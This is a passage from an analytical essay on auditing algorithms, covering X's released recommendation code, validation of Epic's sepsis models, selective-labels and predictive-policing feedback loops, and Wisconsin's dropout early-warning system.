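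Researchers invent fake accounts instead of sampling real users at random, so they can't rely on a small sample to describe a huge population. Results for an account that likes only beauty videos may not apply to a person who likes beauty, football and cooking. Testing ten interests at four ages for both sexes in all 27 EU countries would take 2,160 accounts, with just one per combination. Auditors also need to repeat each test, because YouTube can give different recommendations to accounts with identical histories.

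Recording more videos from the same accounts does not solve this. Each recommendation depends on what the account did earlier, so a chance event on the first day can affect hundreds of later videos. The significance tests in the TikTok audit treat every advertisement as independent evidence. The audit used only one account for each combination of age and interest, so it cannot show how much of the difference between two accounts comes from age and how much from chance.

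Only 1.12 percent of the YouTube histories fell into the far-right group, so Hosseinmardi and colleagues included more of them than a random sample would, to get better estimates for that group.

Findings may also not carry over between countries. Urman and colleagues explain that the same algorithm can produce different results in each language because it has different posts to choose from. Of the audits they reviewed, 100 covered the United States, three-quarters used English, and none specifically examined Hindi. *Empire Amplifier* (2026), an audit of YouTube in Kyrgyz, ran its accounts on machines in Kyrgyzstan and used each account only once so that one test could not affect the next.

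AI agents could make larger audits affordable. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) describes a language model acting out personas built from survey data. The researchers compare each persona with itself under different conditions so that the model's biases cancel out. This works only if the biases are the same in each condition. Suppose the model exaggerates how often a conservative pensioner clicks on angry posts. If one feed contains more of these posts, the exaggeration will inflate the measured difference between the feeds.

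### Reading X's code

Reading the code could replace some of this inference. X, formerly Twitter, published large parts of its recommendation system in 2023 and updated them in September 2025, when it added Grok, its own language model. Elon Musk, who owns X, had said the release would let outsiders determine "with reasonable accuracy" what users would probably see. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), who had also tested the research interfaces, published an audit of the updated code in November 2026. They did not analyse a rewritten version that X released separately in January 2026.

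The code they audited runs to about 615,000 lines. They began at the timeline that users see and worked backwards:

1. List the features that X describes as live or new.
2. Find the code that assembles the timeline and follow it to each feature.
3. Check that the current product still uses that code, and set it aside if not.
4. Trace every piece of information the code uses to its source.
5. Record each source missing from the release, and grade how much of the feature an outsider can inspect.

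They used four grades:

- **Class I, fully inspectable:** the release contains both the logic and its settings, as with the formula that converts an account's reputation to a score from 0 to 100.
- **Class II, parameter-dependent:** the logic is visible, but X can change the settings elsewhere. For example, the code multiplies the score of a post from an account the reader does not follow by 0.75, unless X has set another value.
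- **Class III, interface only:** the code requests a result from a model or service that X has not released, such as Grok's labels for posts.
- **Class IV, opaque:** the code gives only a name, such as a list of "evergreen" posts, which X selects for extra ways of reaching readers.

### One reply's route to a reader

Bekavac and Mayer traced how a reply from an account with a blue checkmark, which X sells as part of a subscription, reaches a reader who does not follow that account. X gathers about 1,700 candidate posts for a timeline. The reply enters this pool through a component that merges about 35 sources of posts from accounts the reader does not follow. Settings that are not in the released code determine which sources are active and how many posts each supplies.

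The system then removes posts that are more than 48 hours old, duplicated or already seen. These rules are fully visible. Next, it attaches the author's checkmark status, a score for how well the post fits the reader's interests, and Grok's labels if that feature is on. All of this information comes from outside services.

A ranking model called Navi, which X has not released, estimates the probability of 15 kinds of engagement with a post, such as a like or a reply. The code multiplies each probability by a weight and adds the results. If the post is a reply and the reader does not follow its author, the code multiplies the total by 0.75 twice, once for each condition, leaving 56 percent of the original score. Up to four filters can then remove the post if Grok has labelled it as gore, adult content, spam or violence. Finally, the system mixes the remaining posts with advertisements and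 other items.

The release lists 30 ranking weights, all set to zero. Those values would give every post a score of zero, so X must set the real ones elsewhere. The choice of weights can reverse the order of two posts. Suppose one post has a 10 percent chance of a like and a 1 percent chance of a reply, and another has chances of 4 and 3 percent. If likes and replies count equally, the first post ranks higher, with a score of 0.11 against 0.07. A file published with the 2023 code counted a reply as much as 27 likes, which would rank the second post higher, with a score of 0.85 against 0.37.

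### Thirteen gaps

The weights are one of 13 points at which the running code depends on something missing from the release. The table lists what X would have to provide to close each gap:

| Part of the system | Class | What X would have to provide | What an auditor could then learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navi, the main ranking model | III | The model, its inputs and its learned weights | How posts get their scores, and how much a checkmark counts |
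| Phoenix, an alternative ranking model | III | The model and its definitions of engagement | Whether and how it ranks posts |
| Interest-similarity scores | III | The services that supply them, and the on/off setting | How a reader's interests affect ranking |
| Reputation scores | II | Calculation settings and copies of the data | How reputation affects ranking |
| Grok's labelling of posts | III | The prompts, the model and the program that stores the labels | How posts get their labels |
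| Meanings of Grok's labels | IV | The definitions, including the political categories | What each label covers |
| Grok's topic categories | III | The category numbers removed from the release | Which topic each score refers to |
| List of evergreen posts | IV | The program that creates the list | What makes a post evergreen |
| Index of evergreen videos | III | The process that fills it | Which videos X can retrieve at any age |
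| Gold, grey and older checkmarks | IV | The system that assigns them | Who gets them, and why |
| Video carousel in the timeline | IV | All of its code | How X chooses and ranks these videos |
| Ranking weights | II | The 30 values in use | Which kinds of engagement X rewards |
| Switches for Grok, Phoenix, evergreen sources and logging | II | The settings in use | Which of these features run at all |

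One file listing the current settings would close the last two gaps. Bekavac and Mayer also ask for documentation of Grok's prompts and its accuracy on each label.

### Code that no longer runs

The release also contains old code that the current product does not use. Bekavac and Mayer found 36 references in this code to parameters that the release does not define. X had published names and default values for all 36 in July 2023 and left the old code in place when it rebuilt the timeline, so the missing definitions are not further gaps.

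One of these parameters let posts by authors with checkmarks skip a filter that required a connection with the reader's network, such as a like from someone the reader follows. An auditor who had not checked whether the code still runs could have accused X of a preference it had already removed. The first 2023 release also multiplied the scores of authors with blue checkmarks by 4 for their followers and by 2 for everyone else. Those multipliers are gone, but the checkmark is still an input to Navi, with an unknown effect. Push notifications still use an older service that puts these authors first by default.

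Bekavac and Mayer suggest that X label the code that is in use and update the public code as the live system changes. In 2023 Musk said that the algorithm would change every 24 to 48 hours, but X has made only two substantial updates to the public code since its first release.

### Why the code is not enough

Even if the published code were complete and current, outsiders could not confirm that X runs it, and X can use different settings for different groups of users. More generally, Sandvig and colleagues argued in 2014 that an algorithm combined with its data can discriminate even if no line of the code mentions race. They noted that experienced programmers disagreed publicly about what one part of Reddit's published ranking code did, and that people investigating it had to feed it data to find out.

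An auditor who had the missing models and settings could make the same kind of check on X by running them on a sample of posts and comparing the results with the timelines that users received. Sock puppets could supply some of those timelines. A mismatch would show that the release was incomplete or out of date.

Released code can also reveal features that tests with fake accounts would miss. Grok can label a post as left, right or neutral, and according to a comment in the code, this label does not affect recommendations. Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in the release that contradicts the comment. But if X turns on a logging option, which is off by default, the system records how many posts of each kind it showed to each user. This logging would not change the user's timeline. The release does not show whether X has turned the option on or what it does with the counts.

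### Reasons for secrecy

Platforms commonly withhold such material to protect trade secrets and prevent abuse. Preventing abuse is a good reason to keep some details from the public. If X published its exact rules for detecting spam, spammers could write posts that avoid them. Reddit, which otherwise published its code, kept part of its vote-counting system secret for this reason. Publishing the ranking weights could also encourage people to post whatever earns the most points, although X's predecessor took that risk in 2023. A list of obsolete code, however, would be of little use to a spammer.

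Neither reason justifies keeping everything from auditors who agree to confidentiality. Sandvig and colleagues describe a proposal to place algorithms with trusted experts, who could examine them without making them public. European law already lets vetted researchers request non-public data, though it does not mention source code.

Disclosure alone is not enough to audit Grok's labels, because a language model may label the same post differently when an auditor runs it again. Bekavac and Mayer therefore want access to stored labels as well as prompts. X labels each post once and saves the result, so an auditor with a random sample of posts marked as spam could count how many were ordinary posts without reproducing Grok's decisions.

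## Comparing predictions with recorded outcomes

An auditor who can link past predictions to later outcomes can check whether the predictions came true, which queries, fake accounts and published code don't allow. Researchers call this external validation when they test a model on people whose data its developers didn't use, usually at another organisation. In *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models*, Saelmans, Seinen and colleagues (2025) reviewed 56 medical models already in use and found external validation for only 27 percent.

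Comparing predictions with outcomes within subgroups can reveal errors that don't show up in overall accuracy figures. Epic Systems, an American company that supplies patient-record software to many hospitals, has a model that predicts which patients will miss an appointment. Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025), in *A global log for medical AI*, recorded 2.9 million of its predictions at a New York health system. The model predicted that 32 percent of patients with evening appointments would miss them, but 59 percent did. Evening appointments made up only 0.07 percent of the predictions, so the error hardly affected the average.

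Receptionists can see who has missed an appointment. Many other outcomes depend on somebody's judgement, or on what staff did after seeing the prediction.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

In 2018 Epic released a model that estimates every 15 minutes whether a patient is developing sepsis, so that doctors can start treatment sooner. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test on 38,455 stays at the university's hospital and found an AUROC of 0.63.

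Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of these stays. The model missed 1,709 of them, or two thirds, even though it raised alerts in 18 percent of all stays. Only 12 percent of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so staff would have had to check about eight patients to find one case. The patients an early warning could have helped most were those with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly, and the model flagged only 183 of them.

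Part of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures comes from how each side defined sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model developed this way predicts which cases of sepsis doctors will recognise and when. Singh's team used a definition closer to the government's and excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened. Singh considered Epic's definition imprecise and of little use to hospitals, though he did not call its analysis wrong.

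The model's performance also varies by hospital. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a later study in which the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the AUROC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 across all published validations of the model's first version.

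### Predictions that follow the doctors

When doctors suspect sepsis, they order blood cultures and a test for lactate, which builds up in the blood when organs are short of oxygen. A model that uses these orders as inputs can score well without giving doctors any new information. If doctors order cultures for 80 percent of patients with sepsis and 10 percent of the others, an alert that flags every patient with a culture order has an AUROC of 0.85.

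Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, checked the first Epic model for this problem. They used the records of 77,000 adults at the Michigan hospital, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). The AUROC was 0.62 when they counted all predictions made before a patient met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when they also excluded predictions made after the first sign that doctors had recognised the illness.

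Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, thought some of the model's inputs might encode doctors' suspicions. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, an Epic spokesperson replied that other organisations had published evidence that the model improved patients' outcomes. Both could be right, because a poor predictor might still help if its alerts made staff check patients more often.

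*When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) explains why standard checks miss this problem. Developers routinely check for leakage, in which a model uses information from after the time of the prediction. A culture order is already in the record when the model makes its prediction, so it passes that check. Testing at another hospital may not help either, because doctors there also order cultures when they suspect sepsis. The paper cites a study of about 42.9 million hospital stays in which models used only administrative data and staff activity, with no laboratory results, vital signs or notes. Their accuracy came close to that published for models that used the full record.

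They recommend testing models on predictions made before the first recorded sign of suspicion, and repeating the test with different signs. This is still imperfect, because a doctor may worry about a patient for an hour before ordering anything. Removing test orders from the model's inputs is not enough either, since a worried nurse may take a patient's blood pressure more often.

A model that depends on doctors' orders can also miss patients whom nobody is worried about. Noori and colleagues logged 223,840 records from BEACON, a system that warns of organ failure in an intensive care unit in Bern, Switzerland. Among patients whose circulation failed within the next eight hours, the average risk score was 0.18 when the last lactate test was less than two hours old, but 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. A doctor could easily mistake the falling score for an improvement in the patient.

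The developers had expected some effect of this kind, but their pre-deployment tests found only a minor one. Those tests left out times when blood pressure or lactate measurements were missing, which is when the problem is worst.

BEACON's alarms may affect which tests doctors order. Patients had a lactate test within four hours of an alarm 74 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent after randomly chosen moments. Noori and colleagues caution that doctors may have noticed the same deterioration independently.

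### Testing the updated sepsis model

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which each hospital can adjust to its own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and the new version performed better than the old one at every site. When they counted only predictions made before doctors had ordered antibiotics, cultures or a lactate test, the AUROC still ranged from 0.80 to 0.90.

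False alarms remained common. With the threshold set to catch 60 percent of sepsis cases and each visit counted once, 13 to 26 percent of flagged patients had sepsis. If every score above the threshold counted as a separate alert, staff would have had to respond to 24 to 69 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis in the next four hours. The study also left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis within an hour of arrival and before a blood count was available, because Epic considers the scores unreliable at that stage. This excluded 30 percent of sepsis cases at Michigan.

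All four health systems were using the alerts during the test, which could have made the model look more accurate than it was. A patient counted as having sepsis only if an organ was failing and doctors had ordered both a culture and antibiotics. Suppose two patients with the same infection and failing kidneys both trigger an alert. If one doctor responds by ordering cultures and antibiotics and the other ignores the alert, the first alert counts as correct and the second as a false alarm.

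Wong and colleagues acknowledge this risk but note that the recorded rate of sepsis did not change significantly after the new version arrived. This is reassuring about the overall rate, but alerts could still have changed which patients were diagnosed. The hospitals had also used the first version's alerts beforehand, so alerts had influenced the earlier rate too.

A silent test, in which the model runs but nobody sees its scores, avoids this problem. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports a silent test of the second version that lasted almost six months in nine Massachusetts hospitals. With the same definition of sepsis, the AUROC was 0.89, within the range found by Wong and colleagues. The alerts' effect on diagnoses therefore probably doesn't explain most of the model's apparent accuracy. With two other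 official definitions, the AUROC was 0.94 and 0.85.

Much of the 0.89 AUROC comes from easy cases. In 68 percent of the visits, the patient went home from the emergency department, and few of these patients had sepsis. Among admitted patients, for whom prediction is harder, the AUROC was 0.75. It was also 0.75 when Dutta and colleagues counted only predictions made before the first lactate order. Yang and colleagues warn that lost information about doctors' suspicions may not explain all of such a drop, because restricting the predictions also changes the mix of patients.

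### What treatment does to the record

Once a hospital ends a silent test and starts using the model, the recorded outcomes change. For example, a model might flag 100 of 1,000 patients. The flagged patients have a 50 percent risk of a dangerous event, and the other 900 have a 5 percent risk. The hospital then begins treating all the flagged patients, which halves their risk.

| | Before treatment begins | After treatment begins |
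|---|---|---|
| Events among the 100 flagged patients | 50 | 25 |
| Events among the other 900 | 45 | 45 |
| Total events | 95 | 70 |
| Share of alerts that prove right | 50% | 25% |
| Share of events the model caught | 53% | 36% |
| AUROC | 0.74 | 0.64 |

Using the model prevents 25 events, but every measure of its accuracy in the table gets worse because treatment prevents events the model predicted. Better treatment would worsen these measures further. If a hospital retrained the model on the new records, it would estimate these patients' risk at 25 percent. With an alert threshold of 30 percent, the alerts would then stop and the number of events would return to 95.

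Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that poor results such as those of the 2021 sepsis study could occur because successful treatment hides a model's accuracy. This doesn't fit the later findings very well, because it doesn't obviously explain why the AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47 when Kamran and colleagues left out predictions made after doctors had recognised the illness.

An auditor who starts after deployment sees only the right-hand column of the table, and has to estimate how many flagged patients would have had the event without treatment.

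### Using untreated patients

The simplest way to compare predictions with outcomes is to look only at untreated patients. This works if treatment was assigned at random, but doctors usually treat the sickest first. Suppose 50 of the 100 flagged patients are confused and have a 70 percent risk of the event without treatment, while the other 50 are alert and have a 30 percent risk. Doctors treat 40 of the confused patients and 10 of the alert ones. Among the 50 untreated patients, 7 of the 10 confused and 12 of the 40 alert have the event. That is 38 percent, though the risk without treatment across all 100 patients is 50 percent.

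Weighting can correct this. Each untreated patient stands in for similar patients who received treatment, so the auditor divides by the chance of going untreated. One in five confused patients went untreated, so each counts as 5. Four in five alert patients did, so each counts as 1.25. The weighted number of events is

7 × 5 + 12 × 1.25 = 50

which is the true figure for the 100 patients.

The weights are right only if the records include everything that affected both the doctors' choices and the patients' risk. If doctors also noticed that some patients looked grey but nobody recorded it, the estimate will still be wrong. Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2025) point out in *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* that weighting is impossible when a fixed threshold decides who gets treatment. If the hospital treats every patient with a score above 10, no patient above 10 goes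 untreated, and the weight would be one divided by zero.

The hospital could pause the treatment and watch what happens. Chen and colleagues note that this may leave a specialised team with nothing to do. It would also leave every high-risk patient without the treatment.

### Estimating the effect of treatment

Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, propose correcting the record with a separate estimate of how well the treatment works. The method takes three steps:

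1. Estimate how much the treatment changes the risk of the people who receive it.
2. Multiply that change by the share of patients treated, before and after the model arrived. The difference is the model's effect on the event rate.
3. Subtract that effect from the observed event rate, and recalculate the model's accuracy.

In the example, treatment lowers the risk by 25 percentage points and the share treated rises from 0 to 10 percent, so the model lowers the observed rate by 2.5 points. Correcting for this raises the rate from 7 to 9.5 percent and returns the share of correct alerts to 50 percent. In simulations, the corrected figures stayed close to the true ones even when the uncorrected share of correct alerts was off by about 65 percent.

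Any mistake about the treatment's effect carries over directly to the result. If the auditor thinks the treatment lowers the risk by only 15 points, they will calculate that 40 percent of alerts were correct. Ansari and colleagues accept that their method needs an accurate estimate of this effect, and that no test can confirm that the records include every factor that would distort the estimate. The method also assumes that the model influences doctors only through its alerts, and that it makes one prediction per patient, whereas the Epic model makes a new one every 15 minutes.

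### Holding some patients out at random

With random assignment, evaluators do not need to know why doctors treated some patients and not others. In a randomised holdout, the hospital withholds either the treatment or the model's output from a randomly chosen group of patients. Withholding the treatment shows what would happen if nobody received it, while withholding the output shows what would happen under ordinary care, in which doctors still treat some of these patients on their own judgement.

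A small holdout takes longer to produce a precise estimate. If the hospital withholds treatment from one in ten flagged patients, the first 1,000 patients include 100 flagged patients, only 10 of them untreated, and the estimate of their 50 percent risk has a standard error of 16 percentage points. Reducing that to 5 points takes 100 untreated patients, or 10,000 patients in all. If the treatment works as well as in the example, those 100 people suffer 25 events that it would have prevented.

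Ansari and colleagues object to withholding a model's output once it has become part of standard care, because patients may come to harm or get less attention. The objection is weaker when nobody yet knows whether the treatment works, or when the hospital has too few staff to treat everyone.

Chen and colleagues want to make holdouts smaller by also using data from the treated group. They prove that averaging the separate AUROCs of the treated and untreated groups produces an error with two parts. One depends on the model's true performance, the average effect of the treatment and how common the outcome is. The other depends on whether the model gives its highest scores to the patients whom the treatment helps most. A model that does this looks worse than it should, because the treatment prevents the events the model predicted.

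The error can therefore lead a hospital to buy the wrong model when the lead of the model that appears better is smaller than the unfair advantage it gets from giving lower scores to the patients who benefit most.

Their alternative, nuisance parameter weighting, reconstructs what the treated group would have looked like without treatment. It does this in two ways and averages the results:

- **From the untreated group's outcomes.** A second model, fitted to the untreated patients, estimates each treated patient's risk without treatment. A patient with a 30 percent risk counts as 0.3 of an event and 0.7 of a non-event.
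- **From the treated group's own outcomes.** Another model estimates how much the treatment changed each patient's risk. If it lowered a patient's risk by 20 percentage points and she stayed well, she counts as 0.2 of an event and 0.8 of a non-event. If she had the event anyway, she counts as 1.2 events and −0.2 of a non-event.

Chen and colleagues tested this on data from 15,806 patients with urinary infections. Laboratory tests had shown whether each of two antibiotics would work for each patient, so the researchers knew the outcome under both. They used one drug as the treatment and the other as the control. With samples of up to 1,000 patients, their method ranked 31 models more accurately than the untreated group alone did. The simple average ranked them less accurately.

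They also used a real trial of 1,518 patients leaving the Michigan hospital, some of whom received a follow-up phone call. The hospital wanted to know whether an Epic model predicted readmissions better than the index the hospital already used. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the Epic model's advantage, an analysis of the untreated group needed more than 1,000 trial patients, while the new method needed 200.

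That fivefold saving is less certain than the antibiotic result, because nobody knows what would have happened to the called patients without the call. A method can also detect a difference more often because it exaggerates the difference. The simple average, which Chen and colleagues had proved to be biased, needed only about 500 patients. Their own method is unbiased only if its estimates of risk and treatment effect are unbiased, and estimates from 200 people can be poor. It also still requires a randomised trial, so it makes a holdout smaller but does not replace it.

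### Outcomes nobody can observe

In medicine, treatment changes the outcome, but the hospital still records one. In bail and lending, a decision can prevent the relevant outcome from occurring. A judge who jails a defendant before trial never learns whether that person would have come back to court, and a bank that refuses a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it. Researchers call this the selective labels problem because outcomes exist only for people whom earlier decision-makers released or approved.

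Suppose an algorithm gives 100 defendants the same score. Half have relatives in the courtroom and a 10 percent chance of missing their next court date. The other half have nobody there and a 40 percent chance. The judge notices the relatives, which the algorithm cannot, and releases only the 50 defendants who have them there. The records then show that 10 percent of people with this score miss court, although the rate would be 25 percent if all 100 were released. More records from the same judge would not correct the error.

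In *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues proposed a partial solution called contraction, which uses the fact that some judges are more lenient than others. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, 18 of whom miss court, and a strict judge releases 80 of 100, 14 of whom miss court. The auditor uses the algorithm to pick the 10 defendants with the highest predicted risk from the lenient judge's 90. If the records show that 7 of those 10 missed court, then jailing them would have left 80 people free, 11 of whom missed court, compared with 14 of the strict judge's 80.

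The auditor knows the outcome for everyone in this comparison, because the lenient judge released them all. The comparison is fair if the court assigns cases to judges roughly at random, so that both judges see similar defendants. The auditor cannot use it to test an algorithm that would release any of the 10 people the lenient judge jailed.

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues studied bail in New York City. They estimated that an algorithm could reduce missed court dates, their main measure of crime, by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people. To get this figure, they had to estimate outcomes for jailed defendants from those of released defendants with similar records. Unrecorded details, such as relatives in the courtroom, can make these estimates inaccurate, so they compared lenient and strict judges to check that such details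 did not account for the algorithm's advantage.

A lender can solve this more directly by approving a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse. It loses money on those who default, but it learns how accurate its model is for people it usually turns away. A court could not so easily jail or release people at random.

### Patrols that create their own records

Police records have a similar gap, since officers discover some crimes only where they patrol. If a model uses those discoveries to decide where to send the next patrol, it can end up directing officers to the same places whatever happens elsewhere. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues described this process mathematically in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2018), using an urn of coloured balls:

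1. The urn contains one ball for each recorded crime, red for the north of a town and black for the south.
2. Each day, the police draw a ball at random, put it back, and patrol the area it represents.
3. If the patrol discovers a crime, the police add a ball of that area's colour.

Suppose a patrol finds a crime on 20 percent of days in the north and 10 percent in the south. The north has two thirds of the crime, so it might reasonably get two thirds of the patrols. But it accumulates crime records faster both because it has more crime and because it gets more patrols, so its share of the patrols eventually approaches 100 percent. Any difference in crime has this effect, though a small one takes much longer.

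If both areas have the same amount of crime, the split of patrols between them depends on early luck. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, a 90–10 split is as likely as an even one. An auditor who compared the model's predictions with the police records would find that they matched, because the patrols had created the records.

The proposed correction is to discard a larger share of the records from heavily patrolled areas. When a patrol discovers a crime, the police add it to the urn with a probability equal to the other area's share of patrols. If the north gets 80 percent of patrols, the urn gains northern records at a rate of 0.8 × 0.20 × 0.2 = 0.032 a day and southern ones at 0.2 × 0.10 × 0.8 = 0.016. This two-to-one ratio matches that of the true crime rates, and patrols settle at two thirds in the north and one third in the south.

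This requires the police to know where their officers actually went. It also assumes that patrols are equally good at finding crime in both areas and don't prevent it. If patrols deter burglars, an area can look safe because officers are there.

Residents also report crimes, whether or not a patrol is nearby. Ensign and colleagues found that such reports weaken the feedback loop but do not remove it unless the police also correct the data on crimes that patrols discover. Victims don't report every crime, however. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021) used survey figures on how often people in each district report crimes to simulate a system for Bogotá that learned only from victims' reports. The system overlooked some high-crime districts where few victims went to the police, and sent patrols to places with less crime and more reporting.

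Most evidence for the runaway loop comes from simulations. In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Lum and Isaac applied a published version of the algorithm behind PredPol, a commercial policing system, to drug crime records from Oakland, California. The algorithm would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although survey data suggested the two groups used drugs at similar rates. Oakland's police were not using the system, and PredPol's makers say they do not use it to predict drug crime.

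Data from a real deployment are less alarming but inconclusive. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) studied an experiment in Los Angeles that randomly assigned officers a map from either the algorithm or a human analyst each day. The racial mix of the people arrested did not differ significantly between the two conditions. Officers made more arrests in the places the algorithm picked, but no more than the higher crime rate there would explain. Brantingham and Mohler had helped found PredPol. Analysts may have been sending patrols to the same neighbourhoods for years, so the experiment could not show whether the analysts and the algorithm were both repeating an old pattern.

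In 2023 the news organisation The Markup compared 23,631 of the company's predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, with crimes later reported to the police. Fewer than 100 of the predictions matched a reported crime of the right type. Predictions can also look wrong if patrols deter the predicted crimes, but a police captain said that the department had hardly used the predictions, so deterrence is unlikely to explain the low number of matches. However, each prediction covered only a small area during one shift, so even useful predictions would usually be wrong. The count also does not show how many matches the police would have got by choosing places at random.

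## Trials and natural experiments on decisions guided by predictions

Checking predictions against records can show how accurate a model is. To find out whether using the model improves anything, researchers have to compare people whose treatment it influenced with similar people whose treatment it didn't. Sometimes they can assign the model at random, and sometimes an organisation's own rules happen to create a fair comparison, called a natural experiment.

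### Dropout warnings in Wisconsin

About 90 percent of pupils in Wisconsin finish high school on time, but in 2019–20 the rate was 94 percent for White pupils and 75 percent for Black pupils. In 2012 the state's education department launched the Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) to raise graduation rates and narrow such gaps. Every year DEWS estimates each middle-school pupil's chance of graduating on time, using more than 40 pieces of information such as test scores, attendance, race and family income, and labels the pupil low, moderate or high risk. The department recommends that schools help high-risk pupils first, but schools decide what help to give and whether to look at the labels.

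*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2025) compared the system's predictions for about 215,000 eighth-graders with their later graduation records. The labels sorted pupils well. In the low-risk group, 97 percent graduated on time, compared with 83 percent of the moderate group and fewer than 70 percent of the high-risk group. The AUROC was 0.80.

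The scores underestimated pupils' chances of graduating, especially for White pupils. Among pupils whose true graduation rate was 80 percent, the predicted rate was about 35 percent for White pupils and 60 percent for non-White pupils. A school that started with the lowest-scoring pupils would therefore reach White pupils before non-White pupils who were just as likely to drop out.

### Comparing pupils on either side of a threshold

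Regression discontinuity estimates the effect of a decision by comparing people just above and just below the threshold that triggers it. Suppose a school tutors every pupil whose predicted chance of graduating is below 75 percent. The tutored pupils were at greater risk to begin with, so a graduation rate of 65 percent among them, compared with 95 percent among the others, would not show that tutoring is harmful.

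A fairer comparison includes only the 200 pupils who scored 74 and the 200 who scored 75. Without tutoring, the two groups should graduate at almost the same rate. If 82 percent of the pupils who scored 74 graduate and 77 percent of those who scored 75 do, the estimated effect of tutoring is 5 percentage points, with a standard error of 4. In practice, researchers fit a line to the results on each side of the threshold and measure the gap between the two lines at that point.

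The method fails if staff can push chosen pupils across the threshold, or if something else changes at the same score. It also measures the effect only near the threshold, so it can't show what tutoring does for a pupil who scores 30.

DEWS gives a high-risk label when a pupil's score plus a margin of error, usually about 3 points, is below 78.5 percent. Perdomo and colleagues compared 1,888 pupils within one point of that line, in districts whose staff logged on to the system at least once a year. They estimated that a high-risk label, instead of a moderate one, raised a pupil's chance of graduating by 4.8 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval −2.0 to 11.6). For a moderate label instead of a low one, the estimate was 2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1).

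A gain of 5 points would be large, about the difference between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. But the data are also consistent with no effect or a small harmful one. The estimate for the high-risk label rose to 5.7 points when the researchers halved the width of the band around the threshold and fell to 2.4 when they doubled it, and the interval around each estimate included zero.

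The study had too few pupils near the threshold to settle the question. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true effect of 4.8 points, the researchers would need about four times as many. The 1,888 pupils came from four year groups, so they would need about 16 year groups.

Even a precise estimate would describe the effect of the label rather than the whole system. If counsellors look at the scores and help everyone near the threshold, the label makes no difference there, even if the system helps. Perdomo and colleagues therefore also tested whether the predictions improved a forecast of graduation that already used all the pupil information behind them. If the predictions had changed what happened to pupils, including them might have improved the forecast. The AUROC was 0.863 with them and 0.862 without. This is weak evidence against an effect, because the predictions depend almost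 entirely on information the forecast already had.

### How schools read the labels

One possible reason for a small effect is that schools didn't know what to do with the labels. The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin’s Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* quotes a superintendent who said, "They just handed us the data and said, 'Figure it out.'" Of the 80 districts that answered The Markup's informal survey, 38 percent used DEWS. Middle schools in the city of Racine once used the system to choose pupils for a programme that sent disruptive children to a separate classroom. The department's guide for schools did not mention that race was one of the inputs.

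Pupils told the reporters that the high-risk label was stigmatising and discouraging. If the label leads to extra tutoring but also makes a pupil or teacher give up, the regression discontinuity estimate combines both effects.

DEWS gives its high-risk label even to a pupil with a 70 percent chance of graduating, so many labelled pupils should graduate even if every score is accurate. The Markup also treated the label as a prediction that the pupil won't graduate, and reported that such predictions are wrong nearly three quarters of the time. A teacher who reads the label this way would badly underestimate most of the pupils who have it. The Markup's statement that the system had no effect on graduation is also stronger than the study supports, because the study could not rule out a gain of 11 points.

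A department spokesperson told the reporters that they had misunderstood the system, but did not explain how. The department later said it was considering changes (García Mathewson, 2023, *Dropout Risk System Under Scrutiny After The Markup Report*).

### Choosing pupils or choosing schools

Perdomo and colleagues also questioned whether Wisconsin needed individual predictions. They trained one model on all the available information and another only on facts about schools and districts, such as average test scores, spending and local incomes. They looked at the 11 percent of pupils ranked most at risk under each model, which is about the share that DEWS labels high risk. Of these pupils, 61 percent graduated under the full model's ranking, compared with 68 percent under the school model's.

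They argue that this difference doesn't matter for targeting help. If a programme adds 5 percentage points to each pupil's chance of graduating, it produces the same number of extra graduates in either group. Wisconsin has about 65,000 pupils in each grade, so helping 11 percent of them would produce about 360 extra graduates.

The argument depends on the programme helping both groups equally. If it prevents one in eight dropouts, it produces about 350 extra graduates in the full model's group and 290 in the school model's. The school model's group could also benefit more, because its pupils have better attendance and test scores and may be easier to help. A trial that offered the same programme to both groups could show which is true.

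Choosing by school misses struggling pupils in good schools, but it allows help that can't be given to one pupil alone, such as smaller classes. Five of Wisconsin's more than 500 high schools account for 10 percent of the state's dropouts. Perdomo and colleagues caution that the result reflects how segregated Wisconsin's districts are and may not apply in a place like New York City.

### Randomising people, institutions or decision-makers

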